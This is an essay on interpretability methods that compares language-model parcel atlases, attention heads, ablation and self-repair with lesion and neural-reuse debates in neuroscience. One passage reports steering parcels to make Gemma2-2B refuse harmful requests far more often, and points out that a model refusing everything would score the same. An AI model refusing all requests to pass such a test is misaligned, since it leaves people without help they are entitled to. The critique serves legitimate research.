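Sun and colleagues tested the atlas, and some of the results are good evidence for the parcels. They gave a language model the parcels' descriptions and new examples from 40 held-out datasets, and asked it to predict which parcels would be active. Its predictions were better than those from random clusters, neurons, or keywords alone. A parcel's description therefore helps predict which texts activate it, including texts that weren't used to write the description. Parcels with similar descriptions in different models also tended to be active on the same sentences, more than randomly paired parcels did. But neither result involves the 45 capabilities, and we would expect both if the parcels mostly tracked topics and types of text.

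In the first intervention test, Sun and colleagues strengthened a parcel to see whether the model's answers moved towards the parcel's description. The answers often did, but the team tried several strengths for each example and kept the best result. Suppose the answer has a 50% chance of moving in the right direction by luck at any one strength. With four strengths and independent outcomes, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. The outcomes aren't actually independent, so luck would produce fewer successes than that, but still more than half. The success rates are hard to interpret without a comparison to random directions put through the same procedure.

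In a second test, suppressing a linked parcel lowered the probability of the correct answers more than suppressing an unrelated one, and the difference was statistically significant. This is evidence that the links aren't only a matter of wording, but it is weaker than it sounds because Sun and colleagues had already used the effects of suppression to choose the links. They mention held-out examples for the comparison of activity, but not for this test.

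As evidence for the hierarchy, they showed that the parcels at each level had descriptions closer in meaning to that level's description than to those of other levels. This result was close to guaranteed, because they had already sorted the capabilities into levels and linked parcels to capabilities partly by meaning.

They also trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people. Models that practised both looking up single facts and answering two-step questions did better on the two-step questions than models that had two or three times as much practice on two-step questions but none on single facts. This experiment has a fair control, and it shows that practising recall helps a model learn to combine facts, which is plausible whatever one thinks of Bloom's taxonomy. It doesn't involve the parcels or test the top level.

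### Using the atlas to explain failures

Sun and colleagues then used the atlas to study cases where a model complies with a harmful request. Parcels with names like "Legal-Moral Evaluation" were more active when the model refused, and parcels for concrete actions and illicit behaviour were more active when it complied. The researchers interpret this as a shift from control to carrying out procedures. A detector based on such differences separated refusals from compliance almost perfectly.

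However, they measured all this activity while the model was writing its answer. A refusal usually mentions law, ethics or harm, and a harmful answer consists of instructions. Features that respond to those kinds of text would show this pattern whether or not they had any part in the decision to refuse or comply. The near-perfect detection is also unsurprising, since anyone can tell a refusal from a set of instructions by reading it.

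Steering gives better evidence. Sun and colleagues strengthened some of the parcels and suppressed others, which raised Gemma2-2B's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%. So the parcels together can change whether the model refuses. The result doesn't show that they evaluate morality or law, because a model that refused everything would do just as well on that set. The result would also have been the same if the parcels had numbers instead of names.

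The atlas predicted human brain activity slightly better than the usual measures of a model's activity did. When people listened to a story, its predictions correlated with their fMRI signals at 0.41, compared with 0.37 for the best alternative, which is respectable for only 270 numbers. Sun and colleagues also wanted to argue that matching parcels and brain regions have matching *functions*, so they had a language model describe each brain region from its Neurosynth associations with 123 terms from the Cognitive Atlas. They were then comparing two sets of descriptions, one based on psychologists' vocabulary and the other on benchmark data.

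Sun and colleagues define the capabilities by tasks for language models and don't claim that these match human faculties. They note, for instance, that a task requiring memory in people may only require a model to look back at its prompt. But they don't test whether the 45 capabilities are good categories for the model, although they already have most of what they would need. If "causal reasoning" is a real unit, the datasets classified under it in the literature should share more active parcels with each other than with datasets from other capabilities, even after controlling for topic and answer format. The parcels would have to come from the clustering alone, without the links based on wording. Han and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their four domains. Some of the 45 capabilities would probably fail this test, as self-regulation did in people.

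## Should a part be named for the tasks it serves or for the operation it performs?

Sun and colleagues gave each parcel in their atlas a single name and then scored the parcel against all 45 capabilities. A part that serves several capabilities is hard to name, and brain regions typically do. Any interesting task also uses many regions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats Petersen and Fiez's remark that there is no "tennis forehand area". A researcher can name a region for one of its tasks, as with the fusiform face area, or for the operation it performs in all of them.

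### One region, many tasks

In *Neural reuse* (2010), Michael Anderson reviewed 1,469 fMRI experiments from eleven domains, such as vision, language, emotion and mathematics. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven. The experiments had all subtracted the activity measured during a control task, so shared demands like looking at a screen shouldn't explain the overlap.

Counting domains exaggerates the variety, though. If one experiment is enough to count a domain, and each domain has about 134 experiments, we would expect a region active in a random 1.3% of experiments to appear in nine domains. Later figures are harder to attribute to chance. Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2012), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, report that 78 large regions were active in an average of 95 out of 1,138 tasks (about 8%), again across nine domains. When researchers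 divided the brain into about a thousand smaller regions, the average fell to five domains, at least partly because each small region was active in far fewer experiments.

Anderson's explanation is neural reuse, in which existing circuits acquire new uses during evolution or development, often without losing the old ones. He separates a circuit's "working", the operation it performs, from its "uses", the tasks to which that operation contributes. A sieve's working is to separate things by size, and its uses include draining pasta and sifting flour. The philosopher Vincent Bergeron makes the same distinction, and in *Cognitive architecture and the brain* he proposes describing each region by the type of operation it performs instead of the kind of information it handles.

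If each region performs few operations but serves many tasks, then domains such as language and attention must differ partly in how their regions combine. To test this, Anderson and his colleagues counted two regions as partners in a domain if they were active together more often than their separate rates of activity would predict. When they compared pairs of domains, the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.60 for regions and 0.09 for partnerships. Most of that gap arises because there are many more possible pairs than regions, and random networks of the same size gave 0.50 and 0.14. The remaining difference is modest but in the direction that reuse predicts, with more overlap in regions and less in partnerships than in the random networks.

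Anderson and Penner-Wilger also tried to identify the function of a small area in the left precentral gyrus, near the back of the frontal lobe. It is active when people think about numbers and when they keep track of their fingers. A database search found 80 tasks that activate it, including judging alphabetical order and holding back a response. They propose that the area works as an "array of pointers", an ordered set of slots that each hold the address of something stored elsewhere. People find it harder to tell 3 from 4 than 1 from 9, and harder to tell neighbouring fingers apart than distant ones, which Anderson and Penner-Wilger take as a sign that number and finger tasks share a circuit.

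But the label doesn't predict this, because a computer is no more likely to confuse slot 3 of an array with slot 4 than with slot 9. They also chose the label after looking at the 80 tasks, so its fit with those tasks is only a weak test of it.

### The region that responds to written words

Cathy Price and Karl Friston faced the same choice in 2005. Laurent Cohen and colleagues had found that part of the left fusiform gyrus was more active when people saw words than when they saw checkerboards, and had concluded that its function was to identify written words. But the region is also active when people name patches of colour or read Braille by touch, as Klein recounts in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*. Dewhurst adds in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies* that other groups had credited it with processing what animals look like.

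Price and Friston wanted a list of functions that would let researchers predict the active region from the function and the function from the region. So they looked for a label covering every task that activates this region, and suggested "sensorimotor integration". They considered "word form identification" misleading because, in their view, people recognize words through the interaction of several regions.

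Klein grants that an abstract label can be informative. Many programs share a subroutine that computes Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. An image program uses it to find detail to discard, and an audio program uses it to separate sounds, but the subroutine performs the same operation in both.

Other abstract labels are useless because they apply to too many parts. Klein's example is a piston in a diesel truck, which normally powers the truck but compresses air to slow it down when the driver uses the engine brake. The description that covers both, he says, is that the piston speeds the truck up, slows it down or keeps its speed steady, which is true of everything under the hood. He thinks "sensorimotor integration" has the same fault, since nearly all of the cortex does it.

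If 99% of tasks involve sensorimotor integration, then seeing the region active can raise the probability that a given task involves it from 0.99 to at most 1. Price and Friston's inference is nearly certain only because its conclusion was nearly certain before the scan.

Klein's piston example is less convincing as a case against operation labels in general. One could say that a piston transfers force between the gas in a cylinder and the crankshaft. This description covers both driving and braking but doesn't apply to the radiator. Klein's description is empty because he generalized over what the piston is *for*. "Sensorimotor integration" seems to have arisen similarly, as a summary of tasks without any account of what the region does to its inputs.

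### Functions that depend on context

Klein would keep the narrow labels and attach each to a context. If the fusiform region identifies word forms when people read, then activity there in a new experiment that also involves reading indicates word identification. The argument is valid, but we can use it only if we know when two experiments share a context. Nancy Kanwisher's group and Alumit Ishai's group both compared responses to faces and houses. Kanwisher's group hypothesized that faces have a specialized process, and took the difference in activity as support for it. Ishai's group regarded recognizing faces and houses as two cases of one process, so they took the same difference to show only how that process varies.

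Klein suggests defining a context by the whole network of active regions, and checking whether tasks we consider similar activate similar networks. For example, moral dilemmas activate a set of regions that is also active when people imagine themselves in someone else's position. He concludes that moral reasoning is a special case of this kind of imagining. This conclusion is also a reverse inference, from a network instead of a region, so its strength depends on how selective the network is. Viola quotes Luiz Pessoa's complaint that a network can also take part in several behaviours, so the problem "is simply passed along to a higher level".

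For some regions there may be no good single label at any level. Textbooks describe area MT, in the visual cortex, as representing motion. In a post for the blog iCog, Burnston points out that over 93% of its cells also represent depth, many even when nothing is moving. Because the same cells do both, neuroscientists can't divide MT into a motion part and a depth part. Burnston would describe the area with an open-ended list of functions, each tied to the contexts in which researchers have found it. The list still distinguishes MT from neighbours such as area V4, which also represents some kinds of motion and depth but, unlike MT, represents curves that bulge towards the viewer. His *Getting over Atomism* extends this approach to networks with many functions.

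Burnston doubts that naming the operation a brain area performs can replace listing the tasks it serves. The most general computations in neuroscience apply to virtually every area, so naming them doesn't distinguish one area from another. But models specific enough to predict how visual area MT responds to moving patterns don't predict how it responds to depth.

Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, replies that MT can have a fixed set of abilities even though context determines which of them it exercises. When a monkey looks at a still picture, MT isn't signalling motion, but it still has that function. This is a sensible way to use the word "function", but it doesn't help much with prediction, because a researcher who knows all of an area's abilities still has to find out which one it will exercise in a new experiment.

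McCaffrey (2015), in *The Brain's Heterogeneous Functional Landscape*, argues that different brain regions need different treatment. On Viola's account of this view, some regions contain separate structures and should be split, as researchers did with the right temporoparietal junction. Others play the same role in every task and should get a more abstract label, and the rest need a label for each context. This seems the most reasonable position on the brain, although researchers have to work out which treatment a region needs before they can name it.

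### Two kinds of attention head

Language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can examine what an attention head does directly. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, which is its attention pattern, and copies information mainly from the tokens with high weights. Researchers have named two kinds of head for what they do, without mentioning any task:

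| | Induction head | Copy-suppression head |
|---|---|---|
| Text so far | red fox, blue bird, red | All's fair in love and |
| Attends from | the second "red" | "and" |
| Attends to | "fox" | "love" |
| Effect on the next token | "fox" becomes more likely | "love" becomes less likely |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a text contains "red fox" and "red" appears again later, the head attends to "fox" and raises the probability that "fox" comes next. It can do this because a head in an earlier layer has added to each token's vector a record of the token before it, so the vector at "fox" records that "red" came before. The induction head would do the same for two words that never appeared together in training.

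The copy-suppression example comes from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Earlier layers predict "love" as the next word simply because it has already appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" because it matches the prediction, then lowers the score for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

Other researchers had already found such heads in two narrow tasks. They called them "anti-induction heads" in one and "negative name mover heads" in the other, because the heads worked against the right answer in both. It was puzzling that training would produce such heads, but the operation they perform, opposing copying, explains it. In both tasks the right answer is a word that appears earlier in the text, so a head that opposes copying also opposes the right answer. In ordinary text the model is often wrong to repeat a word,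 so the head improves its predictions.

### The same heads in another task

Larger structures can recur too. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it has to supply "Matthew". In the second, it reads that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and has to say what colour the pencil is. It handles the two in much the same way:

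1. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "Robert" or "pencil" has appeared before.
2. In the name task, inhibition heads steer later heads away from "Robert". In the colour task, other heads gather information about which object the question concerns.
3. Mover heads attend to one of the candidate words and copy it to the output.

The two circuits had 32 heads between them and shared 25. The researchers who first described the mover heads in GPT-2 small called them "name movers", but that task label no longer fits a head that also moves colours.

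Merullo and colleagues chose these tasks because they suspected the tasks required similar processes, so the amount of overlap is weak evidence of how common reuse is. They note that the name circuit shares almost nothing with a circuit other researchers had found for comparing numbers.

The inhibition heads were active in the colour task but didn't help. In the name task they suppress the repeated name, but here they suppressed all the candidate colours, including the right one, so nothing steered the mover heads towards "blue". The model got only 49.6% of the answers right. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act more as they would in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The higher score is unsurprising in itself, because the adjustment supplied a signal that the model had failed to produce. The mover heads' response is better evidence of a shared mechanism, because it matched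 what the researchers expected from the name task.

We could describe the inhibition heads in Burnston's way, with one entry for names and another for colours. Both entries would be true, but the list would leave out the fact that, in both cases, the heads act against whatever they attend to. We could instead follow Klein and assign the function to the circuit, saying that it selects one of several words in the text. This would explain why the parts belong together. But parts of the circuit also operate without the rest, so we would still need to describe the heads.

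More recent studies found that parts are reused mostly among related tasks, such as the kinds of grammatical agreement that Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested in 2025 and the tasks within each of Han and colleagues' four domains in 2026. Neither result identifies what operation the shared parts perform. The agreement units, for example, might check whether two words match, or some of them might respond to anything unexpected.

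An operation can also stay the same while the parts that perform it change. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models use fairly consistent algorithms across training stages and model sizes, even when different components carry out the steps. So a head's label may become wrong with further training, although the description of the algorithm remains right. Similar heads can also play different roles in different models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to all the names and lower the score of the right one. Merullo and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 medium that also lowers the score of whatever it attends to, but it attends only to the second "Robert", so it helps the model answer "Matthew".

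### Do operation labels escape the ontology problem?

Researchers can test an operation label without first deciding which tasks measure which capacity. McDougall and colleagues used the weights of head 10.7 to calculate what it would do if it attended to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. For 85% of them, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head would lower most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a particular token, and for 96% of the vocabulary, it attended most to that same token. These calculations assume, as a simplification, that each position carries information about only one token, but they don't depend on a definition of memory or reasoning.

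The label doesn't cover everything the head does. McDougall and colleagues measured how much it covers by removing everything except copy suppression. They let the head draw only on the 5% of tokens in the text that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and only lower those tokens' scores. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text. Restricting only which tokens the head could draw on preserved 95.2%, while restricting only its output preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from the head's output rather than from which tokens it draws on.

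The researchers also sampled cases where the head improved predictions most, and classified 80% of them as copy suppression. That figure deserves less weight than the 76.9%, which covers weak effects as well as strong ones, because the strongest cases, like a feature's top examples, may not be typical. It would be useful to have a figure like the 76.9% for every label, since a head described as "mainly" doing something could be doing it 51% of the time.

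On new tasks, the label implies that head 10.7 will tend to hurt performance when the answer repeats a word the model is already predicting, and help when repeating the word would be a mistake. These predictions could be shown wrong, unlike anything that follows from "sensorimotor integration". But McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly, so the label is a better guide to the direction of its effect than to the size. Also, someone who knew exactly what the inhibition heads do to the tokens they attend to still couldn't predict whether those heads would help with colours, because that depends on which tokens other parts of the model lead them to attend to.

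Researchers also have to decide how general to make the label. Induction heads and mover heads both copy what they attend to but choose what to attend to in different ways, so we could say that they perform the same operation or different ones. This is the abstraction problem that Francken and colleagues found with mental functions. The problem is less serious in neural networks because researchers can check both descriptions against the weights and use the finer one when they need a more exact prediction.

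I think it makes sense to name a part for its operation when researchers have identified one, and to list separately the tasks in which they have found it to matter. When they don't know the operation, "active for written words" is a better label than an abstract one that would fit almost any part.

### Reuse and polysemanticity

A reused part and a polysemantic one can look alike, because both are active on inputs that seem unrelated. A mover head that copies names and colours performs one operation on different material, and splitting it into a name copier and a colour copier would hide that. The first neuron in the toy network for French, chess and recipes is polysemantic, becoming more active for French and less active for the other two. Every neuron adds a number along a fixed direction, so describing this one that way would not distinguish it. The three directions are better units here,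 because each has a simple description.

Researchers can tell the two apart by checking whether the part's activity has the same effect in each case. A mover head makes the word it attends to more likely, whether that word is a name or a colour. In the toy network, an activity of −0.5 in the first neuron could indicate chess or a recipe, depending on the second neuron.

Area MT may be more like the toy network than like the mover head. A given firing rate in one of its cells could reflect either motion or depth, and Burnston expects the brain to have some mechanism for telling which. If the pattern of firing across many cells distinguishes the two, neuroscientists could name the pattern for motion and the pattern for depth without finding one label for the whole area.

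## What does disabling or altering a part show about its function?

Disabling a part can show whether anything depends on it, which recording its activity can't. Researchers therefore often turn to interventions when a reverse inference needs support. Neurologists have reasoned this way from brain injuries since the nineteenth century, and psychologists have argued for decades about how much an injury reveals.

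### Two patients and two kinds of memory

Surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as HM. Afterwards HM could not form lasting memories of new events but could still repeat six digits in order. Psychologists call this a single dissociation, because the damage impaired one ability and spared another. It does not establish that short-term and long-term memory are separate systems. Forming a lasting memory might use everything that short-term memory uses plus something extra, and the surgery might have removed only the extra part. Or one system might do both jobs and be too weak, once damaged, for the harder one. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a bad knee, which can stop someone running but not walking, although both depend on the knee.

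A second patient, KF, had the opposite problem to HM's after a head injury. KF could recall only the first of two spoken digits, yet learned new material normally. This should not happen if lasting memories have to pass through short-term memory, and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called it "theoretically impossible" when he first heard of the case. The two cases form a double dissociation. The natural explanation is that each kind of memory depends on at least one component that the other doesn't need.

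Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), lists three assumptions behind this reasoning:

- The mind consists of somewhat independent components.
- Damage can remove components or connections but doesn't add new ones or reorganize the rest (subtractivity).
- The components are arranged in the same way in everyone (universality).

The last is necessary because HM and KF were different people, and neither could have both injuries in turn.

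Even if all three hold, a single system can produce what looks like a double dissociation. Suppose two tasks draw on one shared capacity. Performance on the first holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on the second declines steadily (the numbers are invented):

| | Capacity left | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B | 30% | 10% | 30% |

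Patient A may do better on the first task than on the second, and patient B the reverse, even though both tasks depend on the same capacity and B just has less of it. Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients with each other and require each to outperform the other on one task. These two patients fail that test because A does better than B on both tasks. As long as losing capacity never improves performance, patients who differ only in how much of a single capacity they have can't pass it.

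A double dissociation can occur without separate faculties. Two people with blind spots in different places can each see what the other misses, but we wouldn't call those two patches of the visual field separate faculties. Davies therefore treats a double dissociation as ordinary evidence. It supports whichever theory explains it best, and a better theory can overturn that conclusion. Chater denies that double dissociations are a generally reliable guide to the structure of the mind, but accepts that a particular pattern of damage, even a single dissociation, can count against a particular theory. I don't see much conflict between these positions.

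### Damaging a network with no separate modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, damaged an artificial network that had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words, and produced a pattern similar to one seen in two patients. Patient CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while patient PW could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. The patients' results pass the crossover test, which might suggest a module for each kind of word, but the simulation provides one rival explanation.

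Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes a network that learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. Letters activated a layer of hidden units, which activated some of 98 features of meaning. "Clean-up" units then moved a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. Concrete words had more features than abstract words, but all the words shared the same connections. Removing connections between the letters and the hidden units mainly impaired the network's reading of abstract words. Removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired its reading of concrete words, because their richer meanings made more use of the clean-up.

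Bullinaria objects that the two damaged places did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so that the disagreement is mostly about what to call a "module". In earlier work, he and Chater found that random damage to a large enough network produced only single dissociations, in which the easier items outlasted the harder ones. In a small network, removing one unit can wipe out an arbitrary set of items, and Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each.

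Bullinaria is probably right that Plaut's network had some division of labour. One part turned letters into a rough meaning and another refined that meaning, but a researcher who saw only the reading scores would have labelled the parts "abstract words" and "concrete words".

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network, in which letters connected directly to features of meaning and the features connected to each other. They trained ten networks, copied each ten times, and removed random connections from every copy. Damage to the connections from the letters usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. So the same kind of damage in the same place produced both deficits.

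They counted any copy that did worse on one kind of word than on the other, even if it did badly on both. This test is weaker than Shallice's, and with 100 randomly damaged copies we would expect a few to show the less common pattern by chance. Chance could produce such patients too, and doctors are most likely to write up the striking cases. Plaut had also warned that single cases are hard to interpret, because lesions of the same size had different effects on his network. Interpretability researchers can avoid this problem by repeating a random ablation hundreds of times and reporting the full distribution of results.

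### The Donkey Kong transistor

Methods are hard to judge on a brain because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscientists' methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that powered early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, and enthusiasts had built a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors. They removed the simulated transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

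Removing any one of 1,565 of the chip's transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games and not others, and removing some of these stopped only one game. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would be specialized for Donkey Kong.

A transistor isn't specialized for a game just because removing it stops only that game. Transistors make up simple circuits, such as ones that add binary digits. Suppose one transistor helps to carry a 1 from the third binary digit to the fourth. The chip needs it to add 4 and 4 (100 + 100 = 1000) but not to add 4 and 1 (100 + 001 = 101). If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs this carry while starting up, removing the transistor stops Donkey Kong alone. Someone who named the transistor after the game would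 wrongly expect every other program to run without it, including programs that add 4 and 4. Knowing about the carry would let them predict which programs would fail.

One objection is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains evolved, do far more in parallel and can often work around damage, but they think many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. A better objection is that lesion studies in mammals usually remove whole regions, and that removing a larger unit, such as the console's graphics chip, might separate functions in a sensible way. They accept this, but deny that knowing where a function is located, at any scale, amounts to understanding it. Another objection is that no competent researcher would stop after three games. Jonas and Kording say they are criticizing the naive use of these methods, and that the lesions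 would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

The study shows that comparing a few complicated behaviours is a bad way to find out what a small part does, however precisely one removes it. It doesn't show that lesions are uninformative. The finding matters for language models because most benchmarks test behaviour that is more like playing Donkey Kong than like performing a single addition.

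### When one region's silence disrupts another

Zebra finches learn a song and repeat it almost identically for life. A brain region called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which appears to generate the song's timing. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected Nif with a drug that temporarily silences neurons. The birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had become shapeless, like the babbling of young birds. By the usual reasoning, Nif helps to produce the song.

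They had already destroyed Nif permanently in other birds. When these birds began singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. The birds hadn't sung in between, so they had not relearned the song.

Otchy and colleagues explained the difference by recording from HVC in another group of birds while destroying Nif on one side. Activity in HVC immediately fell sharply, and some of the first songs after the damage were badly degraded. Over the next two days, the activity and the song returned to normal. HVC could produce the song without Nif, but the sudden loss of Nif's input had disrupted it. HVC's neurons may have recovered by becoming easier to excite, as they did in a computer model.

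The same thing seems to happen in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing their motor cortex ruined the timing. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days later it performed as well as before.

*Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that the neuroscientist Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised. He said that the brain works on several time scales and any one manipulation may show only part of the picture. That seems fair, since the drug did reveal that HVC in a normal bird depends on Nif's input to work properly, even though Nif doesn't store the song.

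Full recovery doesn't always mean that the lost region was dispensable in this way. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques in animals, describes two areas that control eye movements, one in the frontal lobe and one in the midbrain. Losing either area impairs an animal's eye movements only for a while, but losing both causes lasting trouble. Because either area can do the job, an experimenter who removed only one at a time might conclude that neither matters.

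### Parts of a language model that offset a loss

A language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so it can't recover over two days as HVC did. But later parts of the model take the output of earlier parts as input, so when that output changes, theirs does too. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer often led another to compensate. This was surprising because nobody had trained these models with missing parts. Researchers now call this compensation self-repair.

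Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is removed. Each head adds to the model's running vector, so one can calculate its direct contribution to the score of the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found this self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the correct token scored higher without the head.

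Perhaps 30% of this repair came from a rescaling step, not from backups. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides the running vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Suppose the correct token scores 10, and one head contributes 0.5 of that. If the divisor stayed the same, removing the head would lower the score to 9.5. But removing it also shortens the vector, say by 2%, so the model divides by a smaller number and the score becomes 9.5 / 0.98 ≈ 9.7. The score falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5, although no other part has taken over the head's function.

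In other cases the compensation is much larger. When GPT-2 small has to supply the right one of two names, three name mover heads copy it to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, or 11%. From this result alone, the three heads would look unimportant, but eight other heads provide most of the compensation. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

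Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant part on any measure taken from one part at a time in the intact model. To find backups, they first remove the main heads and then look for heads whose removal now matters more. This method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method they tried on the intact model scored 67%, above the 50% expected from guessing, so the real backups may not be completely dormant.

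Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a part that was opposing the answer all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the model's preference for the right answer. They varied the signal in these neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. A later part's contribution to the right answer then followed a straight line:

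contribution = *b* + γλ

With the invented values *b* = 0.5 and γ = −2, the part contributes −1.5 in the intact model, so it works against the right answer. Removing the signal raises its contribution to 0.5. A researcher who compared only these two conditions would see a gain of 2 and might call it repair, even though the part follows the same rule in both.

The line's slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 parts tested, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. Copy suppression fits this account, because head 10.7 has less to suppress when the name movers are removed and the model predicts the right name less strongly. McDougall and colleagues had attributed 39% of the self-repair in the name task to this head and a similar one.

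Ahmad and colleagues go further and claim that self-repair has a single explanation, but their evidence for this is weaker. They chose parts whose output promotes or suppresses words to do with truth, and the straight-line relationship held only within the normal range of activity. McDougall and colleagues also found that the other backup heads in the name task work differently, by paying more attention to the right name once the name movers are gone. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divided up the repair that followed the removal of ten heads from GPT-2 XL, and found that parts outside the suppressing heads supplied 0.51 of the total of 0.97. Those parts might follow straight lines too, but the division can't show whether they do.

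Self-repair can also occur when heads keep running but become less accurate. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found it in Pythia-410M, a small model, after storing some heads' weights with only four bits of precision. Self-repair can also grow with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) followed one name mover in GPT-2 and found that the model compensated more for the head's loss as it trained further on the name task.

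### What to put in place of the missing activity

Disabling a component means giving it some other activity, and the results depend on which. Researchers commonly use zero, the component's average over many texts, or its activity on a different text. The dose scale shows how different these can be. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 when a model reads a true statement and 3 when it reads the matching false one. Its average over all kinds of text is 2. The midpoint between true and false is 4, so on this scale 4 counts as no signal:

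| Replacement | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Activity from the other statement | −1 | −1 |
| Average over all text (2) | −2 | 2 |
| Zero | −4 | 4 |

Setting this neuron to zero gives the rest of the model a signal for "false" four times as strong as any it normally receives, rather than removing the neuron's information about truth. On false statements, the model might then assign the right answer a higher probability, and a researcher might conclude that the neuron had been impairing the model's performance.

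Rushing and Nanda studied a head in the last layer of a small model, where only the final division by length could respond to the head's removal. Setting the head to zero sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been supporting that token. The choice of replacement also greatly changed the losses that Han and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-32B.

Replacing a component's activity with its activity on a matched text is usually the easiest intervention to interpret, because it stays within the normal range and tests one known difference. But it misses whatever the two texts share, so testing whether a component matters at all may still require replacing its activity with its average activity. It also helps to check that the damage comes from losing what the component computed and not just from the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation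 Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for an image model by comparing each ablation with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the disabled block computed. How far the rest of the network compensated depended on the content of the disturbance rather than its size.

The measure of success matters as well. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2024 by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda showing that patching results can change with the metric. Arithmetic alone is enough to produce such changes. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and ablating a component lowers the right answer's lead by 3 on each of two questions:

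| | Lead before | Lead after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 6 | 3 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Second question | 1 | −2 | 73.1% | 11.9% |

The component matters equally for both questions when we measure its effect on the lead. It matters about 14 times as much for the second question when we measure probability, and it doesn't matter at all for the first when we measure accuracy. The lead can also miss effects, because a component that raises both answers equally will seem to do nothing. In the name task, this would hide a component that makes the model more likely to answer with a name.

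### Finding a fact and changing it

We might expect the best place to change a fact in a model to be where the model stores it. In 2022, researchers looked for such places using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They disrupted the model's processing of the subject, such as "the Eiffel Tower", so that it could no longer output "Paris". Then they restored the normal activity in one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. Restoring activity in the middle layers often did, and researchers began editing facts by changing the weights there.

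Peter Hase and colleagues then found that the places causal tracing picked out did not predict where editing would work best. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) suggest that the earlier researchers misjudged what these layers do because they never spelled out, step by step, how the model gets from the subject to the answer.

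An edit could also succeed at a different layer from the one causal tracing identifies because layers add to a shared running vector, so one layer can outweigh another. If layer 6 adds 3 to the score for "Paris", an edit that makes layer 9 add 5 to the score for "Rome" will change the answer, even if layer 9 had no part in recalling the fact. Layer 6 can still carry the information, as causal tracing indicates. That location may matter more for erasing a fact than for overriding it, since the model still computes "Paris" in layer 6 after the edit to layer 9.

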